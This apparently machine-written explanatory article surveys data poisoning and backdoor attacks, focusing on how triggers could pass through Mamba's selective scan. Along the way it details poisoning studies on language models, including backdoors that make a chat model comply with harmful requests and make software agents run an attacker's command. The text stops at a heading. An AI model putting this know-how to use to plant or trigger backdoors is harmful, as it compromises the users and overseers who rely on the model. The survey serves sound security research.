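# Data poisoning and backdoors in Mamba-style state space models

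## The basics of backdoors and state space models

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden response, planted during training, that a chosen input pattern triggers later. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so routine testing tends to miss the backdoor. Most of what researchers know about backdoors comes from convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, and transformers, the design behind most large language models. State space models are a newer family. Mamba, the best known of them, reads a sequence one step at a time and stores what it retains in a fixed-size vector called the hidden state. How well a backdoor works in such a model depends considerably on how the hidden state changes from one step to the next.

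Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the simplest case in *BadNets*, using handwritten digits. They started with MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale digit images, and a convolutional network that classified them with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random selection of the training images, brightened one pixel in a corner that is always dark in the originals, changed the labels on the copies, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In one version, they labelled marked images of one digit as another digit, and tried all 90 such pairs. On unmarked digits, the resulting networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on the originals. On marked digits, the networks gave the attacker's label almost every time, failing on 0.09% of images for the worst pair.

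This experiment illustrates most of the vocabulary. Data poisoning is adding or changing training examples to alter what a model learns. Here the trigger is the bright pixel. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned; the digit attack still worked at 10%, and later attacks needed far less. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output, which was 99.91% for the worst digit pair. It excludes inputs already of the target class because, with ten equally common classes, a model without a backdoor would otherwise score about 10% by classifying them correctly.

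Of these numbers, a buyer of the model can usually check only clean accuracy, which did not reveal the backdoor here. In a variant where the backdoor made the network label every stamped digit as one higher, the backdoored network's error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the network without a backdoor.

Some papers report other measures, and confusing them can reverse the meaning of a result. In *BadScan*, Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues (2024) attacked VMamba, an image classifier built on Mamba, and reported its accuracy on triggered images, where a low number means the attack worked. On images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, accuracy fell from 93% to 6%. In *BadViM*, Wu and Zhang (2025) list the same attack in a comparison table with 93% clean accuracy and a 6% attack success rate, and call it relatively weak. They seem to have listed the triggered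 accuracy as the attack success rate.

### What the attacker controls

Backdoor papers make very different assumptions about the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by what the attacker can control. Four levels of access matter for backdoors: some of the training data, the whole training process, the finished weights, and the model's code.

The weakest attacker controls only some of the data, and slips altered examples into a collection that someone else will train on. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot change the labels, so every poisoned example is correctly labelled. To use a backdoor, the attacker must also be able to show the model the trigger later; NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*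 (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker with this level of control. The attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can alter images and labels, but cannot change the training settings, the gradients or the loss function (the quantity that training minimises).

An attacker who runs the whole training process can do much more. Gu and colleagues considered outsourced training, where a customer sends a cloud provider the specification of a network and gets trained weights back. Their digit experiment strictly belongs in this category, though people usually cite it as plain data poisoning. For some attacks they had to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge, which someone who only contributes images to a dataset cannot do. Wu and Zhang use this control far more heavily. They add a loss term that pulls the hidden state of a triggered image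 towards the average hidden state of the target class, and they redesign the trigger as the model changes.

An attacker with access to the finished weights may not need to train the model. They can edit the parameters directly, or upload a tampered model to a public repository for others to download and adapt.

Finally, a backdoor can be placed in the code that defines the network. In the attack by Deshmukh and colleagues, VMamba scans the image normally unless a check on the input finds the trigger, in which case it uses a scrambled scan. This switch doesn't depend on the weights, so the attack stretches the usual definition of a backdoor as something planted in training.

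Results for backdoors planted at one level (data, weights or architecture) do not transfer to another. The clearest evidence comes from convolutional networks. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared a backdoor from poisoned data, one from hand-edited weights and one built into the architecture. When the victim used the model as delivered, all three worked, and the trigger cut accuracy on a ten-class image task from around 80% to between 10% and 20%. When the victim fine-tuned the model (continued its training on new data), the hand-edited backdoor disappeared after a single pass through that data and the data-poisoned one faded slowly, while the architectural one stayed. When the victim discarded the weights and trained from scratch, only the architectural backdoor remained. Whether retraining removes a backdoor therefore depends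 on what the attacker altered. For state space models, Deshmukh and colleagues report that their code-level backdoor also survives retraining from scratch.

Someone who controls training can also poison the data, so any attack that needs only poisoned data is available to them. An attack that requires control of training may not work for someone who can only poison data. For example, Wu and Zhang report attack success rates above 99% on Mamba-based image classifiers, but this is weak evidence of what someone could achieve with a few altered pictures. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that researchers use "poisoning" for both situations, although the techniques and security implications differ a lot.

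### Backdoors and adversarial inputs

An attacker makes an adversarial input after training, by finding a small change to an input that causes a model nobody has tampered with to give a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious program, whereas a backdoor is a flaw that an attacker put there. Screening the training data can in principle catch a poisoned example, but not an adversarial input, which isn't in the training data.

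*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that certain short phrases in a prompt make a Mamba language model lose track of the text before them. On a test of retrieving facts from scientific abstracts, the phrases cut the score of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model by 62% on average. These phrases are adversarial inputs in the vocabulary above, because the attack alters no training data or weights, although the paper calls them "triggers" and their effect "poisoning". They are still relevant to backdoors because they exploit the same update rule that a planted trigger must act through.

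### The selective scan, step by step

A state space layer works through a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of text, patches of an image or sensor readings. For the token x_t at step t it computes a new hidden state h_t and an output y_t:

h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A)

The layer computes three quantities from the current token: the step size Δ_t, which is always positive, and the vectors B_t and C_t. A is learned during training and is the same for every token. Its entries are negative, so Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A) always lies between 0 and 1. The layer shrinks the old state by multiplying it by Ā_t, then adds the new token, weighted by B̄_t, which depends on Δ_t and B_t. The output is a mixture of the new state's entries, weighted by C_t.

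Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced the dependence of Δ, B and C on the current token and called it selection. The whole procedure is called the selective scan. Earlier state space models used the same Δ, B and C for every token, so they could not store one token and skip the next. On a test of copying certain tokens scattered among filler, adding selection to an older layer raised its score from 18.3% to 97.0%.

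A hidden state of one number is enough to see what Δ does. Following a special case that Gu and Dao work out, let A = −1 and B = 1. Then Ā_t is e^(−Δ), B̄_t is 1 − e^(−Δ), and the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the new token. Suppose the state starts at 0 and the tokens 8, 2 and 1 arrive with step sizes of 0.693, 0.01 and 3:

- Step 1: 0.500 × 0 + 0.500 × 8 = 4.00
- Step 2: 0.990 × 4.00 + 0.010 × 2 = 3.98
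- Step 3: 0.050 × 3.98 + 0.950 × 1 = 1.15

At step 2 the step size is close to zero, so the second token barely changes the state. At step 3 the step size is large, so the third token overwrites nearly everything in the state.

Retention is the fraction of a signal written at one step that is still in the hidden state at a later step. The first token wrote 4.00 into the state, and two steps later 0.990 × 0.050 of that is left, or about 4.9%. In general, retention is the product of all the Ā values since the signal was written. For a single number in the state, this equals exp(A × the sum of the step sizes since then). Many small step sizes add up, so a signal can fade over a long sequence without any single token wiping it out. Within one layer, how much of a trigger remains depends on the tokens after it, because they set the later step sizes.

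The attack by Le Mercier and colleagues uses a run of tokens that cause strong forgetting. These tokens shrink the old state geometrically, and the last one also adds a large contribution to the state.

The published formula and the released program differ in one respect. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out that Mamba's code weights the new token by Δ_t B_t, an approximation to the formula in the original paper. Retention stays the same, because Ā_t does. The amount written does not:

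| Step | Token | Δ | Share of old state kept | State, published formula | State, released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 4.00 | 5.54 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 3.98 | 5.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.050 | 1.15 | 3.27 |

The code and the published formula nearly agree when Δ is small. When Δ = 3, the code gives the new token a weight of 3, while the formula gives 0.95. Using the formula therefore underestimates how much a single token can change the state.

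A real layer runs many such updates in parallel. It splits each token into channels, and each channel has its own small set of state numbers, each with a different value of A. Gu and Dao start these values at −1, −2, −3 and so on. With 16 numbers per channel and a step size of 0.1, the number that decays slowest keeps about 90% of its content at each step, and the one that decays fastest keeps about 20%. So one layer has both long and short memories at the start of training, and training can then change the balance between them.

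### How attention and convolution differ

When a transformer processes a token, its attention layers compare that token with every earlier one and draw on those that match. The model therefore stores a record of each earlier token, and this store grows with the sequence. Gu and Dao describe attention as not compressing the past at all, whereas a state space model must compress it into a hidden state of fixed size. At position 3,000, attention can still access a trigger from position 3, but a state space layer can use only what remains of it in the hidden state.

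Attention requires computation that grows with the square of the sequence length, which is the main reason for the interest in Mamba. *Vision Mamba* (Zhu, Liao et al., 2024) tested its Mamba-based image model, Vim, against a comparable transformer on images of 1,248 by 1,248 pixels. Vim ran 2.8 times as fast and used 86.8% less GPU memory.

A convolutional filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to one window of the input after another. The network covers larger areas by stacking layers. This local processing is well suited to detecting a compact trigger. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their backdoored digit-recognition network had become dedicated trigger detectors.

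For a trigger to work through a selective scan alone, the scan has to write it into the state, enough of it has to survive later updates, and it has to reach the readout, the step that takes the model's final prediction from the sequence (such as from the last position or an average over all positions). This is an inference from the equations, not a measurement, and actual Mamba models are more complicated. A Mamba block has a short convolution before the scan. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes this convolution as a local memory, so it may already have picked out a compact trigger before the scan begins. Vim also adds each block's input back to its output, so information about a trigger can stay at its own position through many layers, even where the scan's state no longer holds it, and a later layer can write it into the state again.

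To isolate the scan's contribution, Lee and colleagues compare Vim with MambaOut, an image model with similar convolutional blocks but no state space part.

### Mamba-2 and hybrid models

Mamba-2 (2024) keeps the update but simplifies A. It groups channels into heads, and every number in a head's state decays at the same rate. This makes the computation fast on graphics hardware and allows larger states. *TIDES* (2026) identifies the single decay rate per head as the drawback. A channel can no longer mix long and short memories, though different heads can still decay at different rates.

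Mamba-2 also made clear that state space layers are closely related to attention. Lahoti and colleagues explain that the whole layer can be written as a table of scores between pairs of tokens, much as in attention, with each score multiplied by a decay factor. For tokens s and t, that factor is the retention between step s and step t. The layer therefore compares each token with all earlier ones, but gives a comparison less weight the more the state has forgotten between the two steps.

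Many of the large language models that use Mamba are hybrids, which combine state space layers with attention layers. Mamba blocks make up seven eighths of Jamba, a family with up to 398 billion parameters, and Nemotron-3-Nano uses Mamba-2 blocks. Le Mercier and colleagues used their adversarial phrases to test whether the attention layers could recover what the scan had lost. Phrases in plain language barely affected a Jamba model, but phrases optimised with access to a model's internals made its score collapse. Attention gave partial protection, at least against that kind of input. A backdoor is different because training could also teach the attention layers to respond to the trigger.

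### Turning an image into a sequence

An image has no natural reading order, so a vision model has to impose one. Vim cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a standard image of 224 by 224. It turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and includes a class token to represent the whole image. Each block then scans the sequence forwards and backwards and adds the two results, because a forward scan alone would give each patch information only from the patches before it. In the smallest version, each scan keeps 6,144 numbers (16 for each of 384 channels), regardless of the number of patches.

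Vim makes its prediction from the class token, whereas Wu and Zhang treat the final hidden state, after the last patch, as the summary of the image. This difference matters when reasoning about triggers, because the position of the readout determines how many steps a trigger's effect must last.

*VMamba* (2024) describes a model that unrolls the image patches along four paths, some horizontal and some vertical, scans each path separately, and merges the results back into a two-dimensional map. In a single row-by-row scan of Vim's 14-by-14 grid, two patches that touch vertically are 14 steps apart, but a vertical path makes them neighbours. VMamba starts from much smaller patches, so its first stage covers 56 by 56 positions, and later stages use progressively coarser grids. While tuning the model for speed, its designers also cut the hidden state from 16 numbers per channel to one, so the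 one-number example above is closer to a working vision model than it may seem.

### What changed in Mamba-3

The newest generation, which Lahoti and colleagues published in March 2026, does change the update. The new state now draws on the previous token as well as the current one:

h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + β_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t

Here α_t = exp(Δ_t A_t) is the same exponential decay as before, except that A now also depends on the token. A number λ_t between 0 and 1 divides the weight between the current and previous tokens, with γ_t = λ_t Δ_t and β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t. Setting λ_t to 1 gives the Mamba-2 update. A step size Δ_t near zero still leaves the state almost unchanged, and a large one suppresses both the old state and the previous token's contribution, because both are multiplied by α_t.

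The state in Mamba-3 is also complex-valued, so pairs of state numbers rotate by an angle that depends on the input, in addition to shrinking. Rotation lets the model track things that Mamba-2 cannot, such as whether it has read an odd or even number of ones. It also makes retention a less complete description of what happens to a signal, because the signal can keep most of its strength but change direction. Mamba-3 also drops the short convolution, which served as a separate local detector before the scan.

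The backdoor experiments by Lee, Deshmukh, Wu and their co-authors predate Mamba-3 and used Vim, VMamba and related vision models, so they don't show how a trigger behaves under the new update. The original equations are still the relevant ones for vision models for now. *Beyond ZOH* (April 2026), a comparison of alternatives, found that most Mamba-based vision architectures still convert Δ, A and B into Ā and B̄ in the original way.

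## How poisoned examples train a hidden response, and how many are needed

Ordinary training is enough to install a backdoor. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss, and the poisoned examples are part of that average. If they make up a share ε of the data, the loss has two parts:

total loss = (1 − ε) × loss on clean examples + ε × loss on poisoned examples

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) uses this form to analyse poisoned training. A model that has learned only the real task gets the poisoned examples badly wrong. Learning to respond to the trigger is an easy way to reduce this error, because the trigger appears in every poisoned example and almost never in a clean one. It therefore reliably predicts the attacker's label, and responding to it adds almost no error on clean data.

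Suppose a classifier with two classes computes a score s for the attacker's target class and gives that class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An image's natural features add 4 to s if the image belongs to the target class and subtract 4 if it belongs to the other class. The trigger adds a weight w, which starts at 0. One training example in a hundred is poisoned, meaning it is an image of the other class with the trigger and the target label.

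| Trigger weight w | Score of a poisoned example | Loss on poisoned examples | Loss on clean examples | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 4.018 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 8 | +4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At the start, the poisoned 1% of examples account for 69% of the loss. Raising w to 8 removes nearly all of the poisoned examples' loss without changing the clean loss, because clean images don't contain the trigger. The model could also fit the poisoned examples by relying less on natural features, but that would raise the loss on the other 99%.

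The same example gives a rough estimate of how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Under plain gradient descent, each poisoned example raises w by the learning rate times (1 − p), divided by the batch size, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the target class. Clean examples don't change w. With a learning rate of 1 and batches of 100, it takes about 500 poisoned examples to bring w to 4, where the trigger cancels the natural evidence, whether the training set has 50,000 examples or 50 million. Real networks have no separate trigger weight, and clean training can wear away a learned response, so the number needed is only approximately independent of the amount of clean data.

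Backdoors are easy to learn in real training, too. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, reports that models generally learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones, and that most of the samples with the lowest loss after training are poisoned. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) calls the backdoor a "secondary task" alongside the main one.

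Poisoned examples can also train a hidden response in models that aren't neural networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes backdoors in logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Attack success rates ranged from 96.7% to 100% on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. A random forest doesn't learn by gradient descent, so the weakness seems to come from fitting the data, whatever the method.

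### The first attacks

Gu and colleagues first imagined two networks side by side, one doing the real task and one detecting the trigger, with a final layer that merges their outputs. An attacker who can't change the architecture has to get the same behaviour from the weights of a single network. This worked in their digit experiments, which also showed the trade-off in the two-part loss. With a larger share of poisoned images, the backdoor became more reliable, but the error on clean digits rose.

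They then attacked a detector for US traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Each backdoored detector classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% without a backdoor. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In detectors trained to mislabel stickered signs at random, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present, which fits the idea of a second task within the same weights.

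*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor its training data and can only add samples. The attacks targeted face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. One kind of trigger was a pattern blended faintly into the whole picture, and another was a pair of reading glasses that a person could wear in front of the camera. Around 50 poisoned images, or 0.008% of the data, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Five were enough when the attacker only wanted variations of one particular image to get the target label, which is easier to learn because the model doesn't have to recognise a pattern across many different faces.

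### Backdoors with correct labels

Both of these attacks use wrong labels, which someone inspecting the data might notice. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) gives this as the main weakness of such "dirty-label" attacks. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that belong to the target class.

Simply adding the trigger to correctly labelled images works poorly. In the worked example, an image of the target class already scores +4, so the model gives the correct label a probability of 98.2%. This leaves hardly any error for the trigger to correct, so the push on w is 0.018, about 55 times weaker than the 0.982 from a mislabelled image.

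Turner and colleagues, in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), got around this problem by making the natural features less useful before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative network to move an image part of the way towards another image. A survey, *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), explains that the attacker has to move the image far enough that its main features stop helping the model, but keep it close enough that a person still agrees with the label. The other method first applies a small adversarial change to the image. If either method reduced the natural score in the worked example to 0, the push on w would rise to 0.5. Turner and colleagues found that the loss on these images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, so the model could classify them correctly only by using the trigger. Both methods were significantly more successful than only adding the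 trigger to correctly labelled images.

Correct labels still cost the attacker a lot of examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports two clean-label attacks that reached success rates of only 48% and 2% when 10% of the target class was poisoned, so its main experiments poison half of the class. These percentages refer to one class. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, 10% of a class is 1% of the whole. (Correctly labelled examples can also harm a state space model with no trigger involved, which is the subject of the next section.)

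### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked what a family of models must be able to do for a backdoor to be possible. They consider problems with two classes in which some model in the family classifies ordinary data perfectly, and triggers that don't change an input's true class. They define the family's memorisation capacity, which is roughly how much irrelevant material a model can memorise on top of its real task. Formally, it is the largest number k of non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs such that, however the sets are labelled, with one label per set, some model in the family reproduces those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1.

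Manoj and Blum prove that a successful backdoor attack exists if the model family can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs from the class the attacker wants to disguise, and that no attack can meet their definition of success if it can memorise none.

Whether a linear classifier has spare capacity depends on the data. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, but real data vary in only s independent directions. The memorisation capacity is then at least d − s, because the classifier's weights in the unused directions can change without affecting its output on real data. The bright pixel that Gu and colleagues added to a normally dark corner is a trigger of this kind. If real data fill a convex region in every direction, the capacity is zero, because any change to the boundary misclassifies some ordinary inputs. More flexible models can have spare capacity even then. For example,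 if a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 can switch labels more often than the task requires, it can use the extra switches to memorise small sets.

The theorem also gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples. Up to a constant, it is

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε_adv

where VC is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of models is, ε_adv is the rate at which the trigger may fail, and δ is the probability that the attack fails altogether. The number of clean examples doesn't appear. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisoned share can therefore become vanishingly small, provided the quantity is large enough.

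The theory assumes a learner that fits every training example perfectly, which large language models don't do in pretraining. A network with billions of parameters also has a very large VC dimension, so the formula would give a far higher number of poisoned examples than real attacks have used. The theory gives a reason to expect that the number of poisoned examples matters, but it doesn't help predict how many an attack needs.

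### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they would take more poisoned documents to backdoor.

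The researchers trained transformers with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

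The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of a short excerpt of ordinary text, the trigger, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the two continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

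The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in all the models, after they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

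In the main comparison, model size and clean data grew together, so two effects could have cancelled out: more clean text might dilute the poison while larger models learn from fewer examples. The runs with half and double the text argue against strong dilution, though they cover only a factor of four. Further experiments varied the mixture more widely:

- **Continued pretraining.** The researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. Success mainly followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen.
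- **Fine-tuning for harmful requests.** They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on success.
- **Fine-tuning through a company's interface.** GPT-3.5-turbo learned the switch to German, with more than 80% success, from between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. This held for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

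The number of poisoned samples needed depended much more on how training was done. For GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from about 20 to 90. In the worked example, the number would also rise, but 16-fold. Packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made each one less effective, and the researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Poisoned samples at the end of fine-tuning did little when the learning rate had already fallen close to zero.

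The figure of 250 comes from tests of one behaviour under one kind of training. Gibberish and a change of language are simple responses, and the pretraining experiments did not include the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours need more data.

### Count, share and contrast

In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues planted a backdoor in software agents built on Qwen3-4B, an open language model. When the trigger appears, the agent performs an extra action that the user didn't ask for. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their threshold of 90% success, and success became common from about 1,000. There was no steady trend with the poisoned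 share of the training data.

Results near the threshold depended heavily on chance. In one group, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether a given number of poisoned examples is enough.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which only the pretraining text was poisoned. The models then went through clean post-training to become command-line agents, and the researchers checked whether the trigger still made an agent run the attacker's command. For a 4-billion-parameter model and a rare trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, gave a success rate of only 1.4%, even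 though one working attempt out of 32 counted as a success. With 200 times as much poison, the rate reached 20%. The results at low poisoning rates come from single runs, and because the corpus size was fixed, they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. They do show that 250 poisoned documents are not enough in every setting.

The study also isolates the effect of model size, because all its models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and ordinary text as the trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This makes it more plausible that better learning in larger models helps explain why Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed a constant number of poisoned examples.

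Clean data also teaches the model when *not* to give the planted response. Pallakonda and colleagues saw this in the runs where the model learned the backdoor. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 models gave the planted response on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 models when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where a backdoor forms only when clean data is added to the poisoned data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the model generated without the German instruction and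 in reply to requests that didn't mention the name, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name, but didn't do so for other names. Training for more steps on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

An image classifier gave a similar result. Its training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch added, all labelled 7. The patch then almost always produced a 7 on those digits, but did so only 9.8% of the time on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the rate on 5, 6, 8 and 9 to 60.5%. The clean images had their correct labels, so among the digits 0 to 4 only the patch now predicted the label 7.

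Clarke and colleagues summarise the effect in a simple regression model. The strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger through training. If a = 50 and c = 1,500 (illustrative values), training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, the same 100,000 matching clean examples give L = 0.06. So clean data can strengthen the backdoor, but a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. The formula is only a rough guide and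 can't explain, for instance, why another model learned the German response from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

The poisoned share of the training data does affect ordinary performance. Halder and colleagues trained language models on text with a controlled share of random corruption and measured perplexity on clean text. They prove that if the loss varies smoothly with the poisoned share, the damage should generally grow with the square of that share, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Their trained models instead followed a power law with a non-integer exponent. They didn't measure attack success, but the result fits with how hard it is to notice a few hundred poisoned documents by testing a model on clean data.

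### What carries over to a selective scan

All the language models in these experiments were transformers, but much of the learning account depends on the loss, the data and the optimiser, so it should also apply to Mamba. A state space model trained on the same poisoned examples minimises the same two-part loss. The learning rate, batching and the contrast with clean data also act outside the model's own computation. The choice of optimiser can determine whether a backdoor forms. When Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight, with plain gradient descent, their German backdoor never appeared in the model they tested.

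Architecture still matters in some tasks. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that in object detection, one older attack that makes a detector mislabel objects worked on only two of the tested architectures, and only when more than half of the data was poisoned. Attacks that make a detector miss objects required control over training as well as data.

In Mamba, the error signal takes a less direct route back to the trigger than it does with attention. During training, the gradient has to travel from the readout to the step where the trigger entered the state. In a single selective scan, the derivative of the later state with respect to the earlier one is exactly the retention between the two steps. Weak retention therefore hinders a backdoor because less of the trigger reaches the readout and less of the error signal gets back to the weights that wrote the trigger into the state.

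In the worked example, if only a fraction r of the trigger survives, it adds r × w to the score, and each poisoned example changes w by only r times as much. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore grows as 1/r². It would rise from 500 to about 2,000 if half of the trigger survives, and to about 50,000 if a tenth does.

This calculation covers one scan trained with plain gradient descent, and no one appears to have tested it. The effect should be weaker in real models because adaptive optimisers enlarge small gradients, some entries of the state decay much more slowly than others, and the connections around each block let information bypass the scan. Training can also change how much the layer retains, but only within limits. The step sizes after the trigger depend on later tokens, which are usually ordinary, so making the layer retain more there would also change its behaviour on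 clean inputs. The exception is when an earlier layer or the short convolution has already passed information about the trigger to those tokens.

In terms of Manoj and Blum's theory, a Mamba model would be immune to a trigger only if no setting of its weights could carry the trigger to the readout without hurting performance on the real task. A fixed-size state doesn't guarantee this immunity. The scan seems more likely to change how many poisoned examples an attack needs than to make the attack impossible.

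The gibberish backdoor would probably be among the easiest to transfer. The random tokens come immediately after the trigger, and a language model receives an error signal at every token, so the gradient has only a few steps to travel back to the trigger. Once the gibberish has started, the recent tokens also cue the model to continue it. An image classifier that reads out its answer many patches after the trigger is a harder case.

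No published experiment appears to vary the number of poisoned examples for a Mamba language model. The closest work, by Le Mercier and colleagues, alters the prompts given to unpoisoned models. A later section covers poisoning-rate curves for the image model Vim, but these can't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a Mamba model trained on text.

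## Correctly labelled training data that makes a state space model fail

Poisoned data can also make a model worse without planting a trigger. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander et al., 2024) proves that adding a single correctly labelled training example can do this to a state space model.

A large network can usually fit its training data equally well in many ways, but only some of them work on new data. Gradient descent tends to find one that does, and researchers call this tendency implicit bias. In the proof, the extra example changes which solution gradient descent finds.

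### A student that learns from a teacher

The layer in the proof is simpler than Mamba's. Its hidden state has d entries, and entry j follows the rule

h_j(t) = a_j h_j(t−1) + b_j x(t)

The output is the sum of the entries, each weighted by c_j. The factor a_j determines how much of an entry is kept from one step to the next. In Mamba, the corresponding factor changes with each token, but here it is the same at every step.

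A small state space model, the teacher, labels each training sequence with its output at the last step. A larger one, the student, learns from these sequences by minimising the squared error. Every label is correct because the teacher's output defines the ground truth.

The outputs at every delay k after a single input of 1 describe such a system completely. For the student, this response is the sum of c_j b_j a_j^k over all state entries j. The generalisation error is the largest gap between the student's and the teacher's responses up to a chosen length. A student with more state entries than the training sequences have steps can match the teacher at every delay within the training length and still be wrong by any amount one step later, so low training loss does not guarantee low error on longer sequences.

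Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022) had already proved, in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, that if gradient descent reaches zero loss, the student is correct at every sequence length. They assumed unlimited random training sequences of one length, at least twice the teacher's state size plus one. They also assumed that each system's input and output weights match (b_j = c_j), which for the student approximates starting near zero. Slutzky and colleagues asked what happens with a finite training set.

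### The theorem

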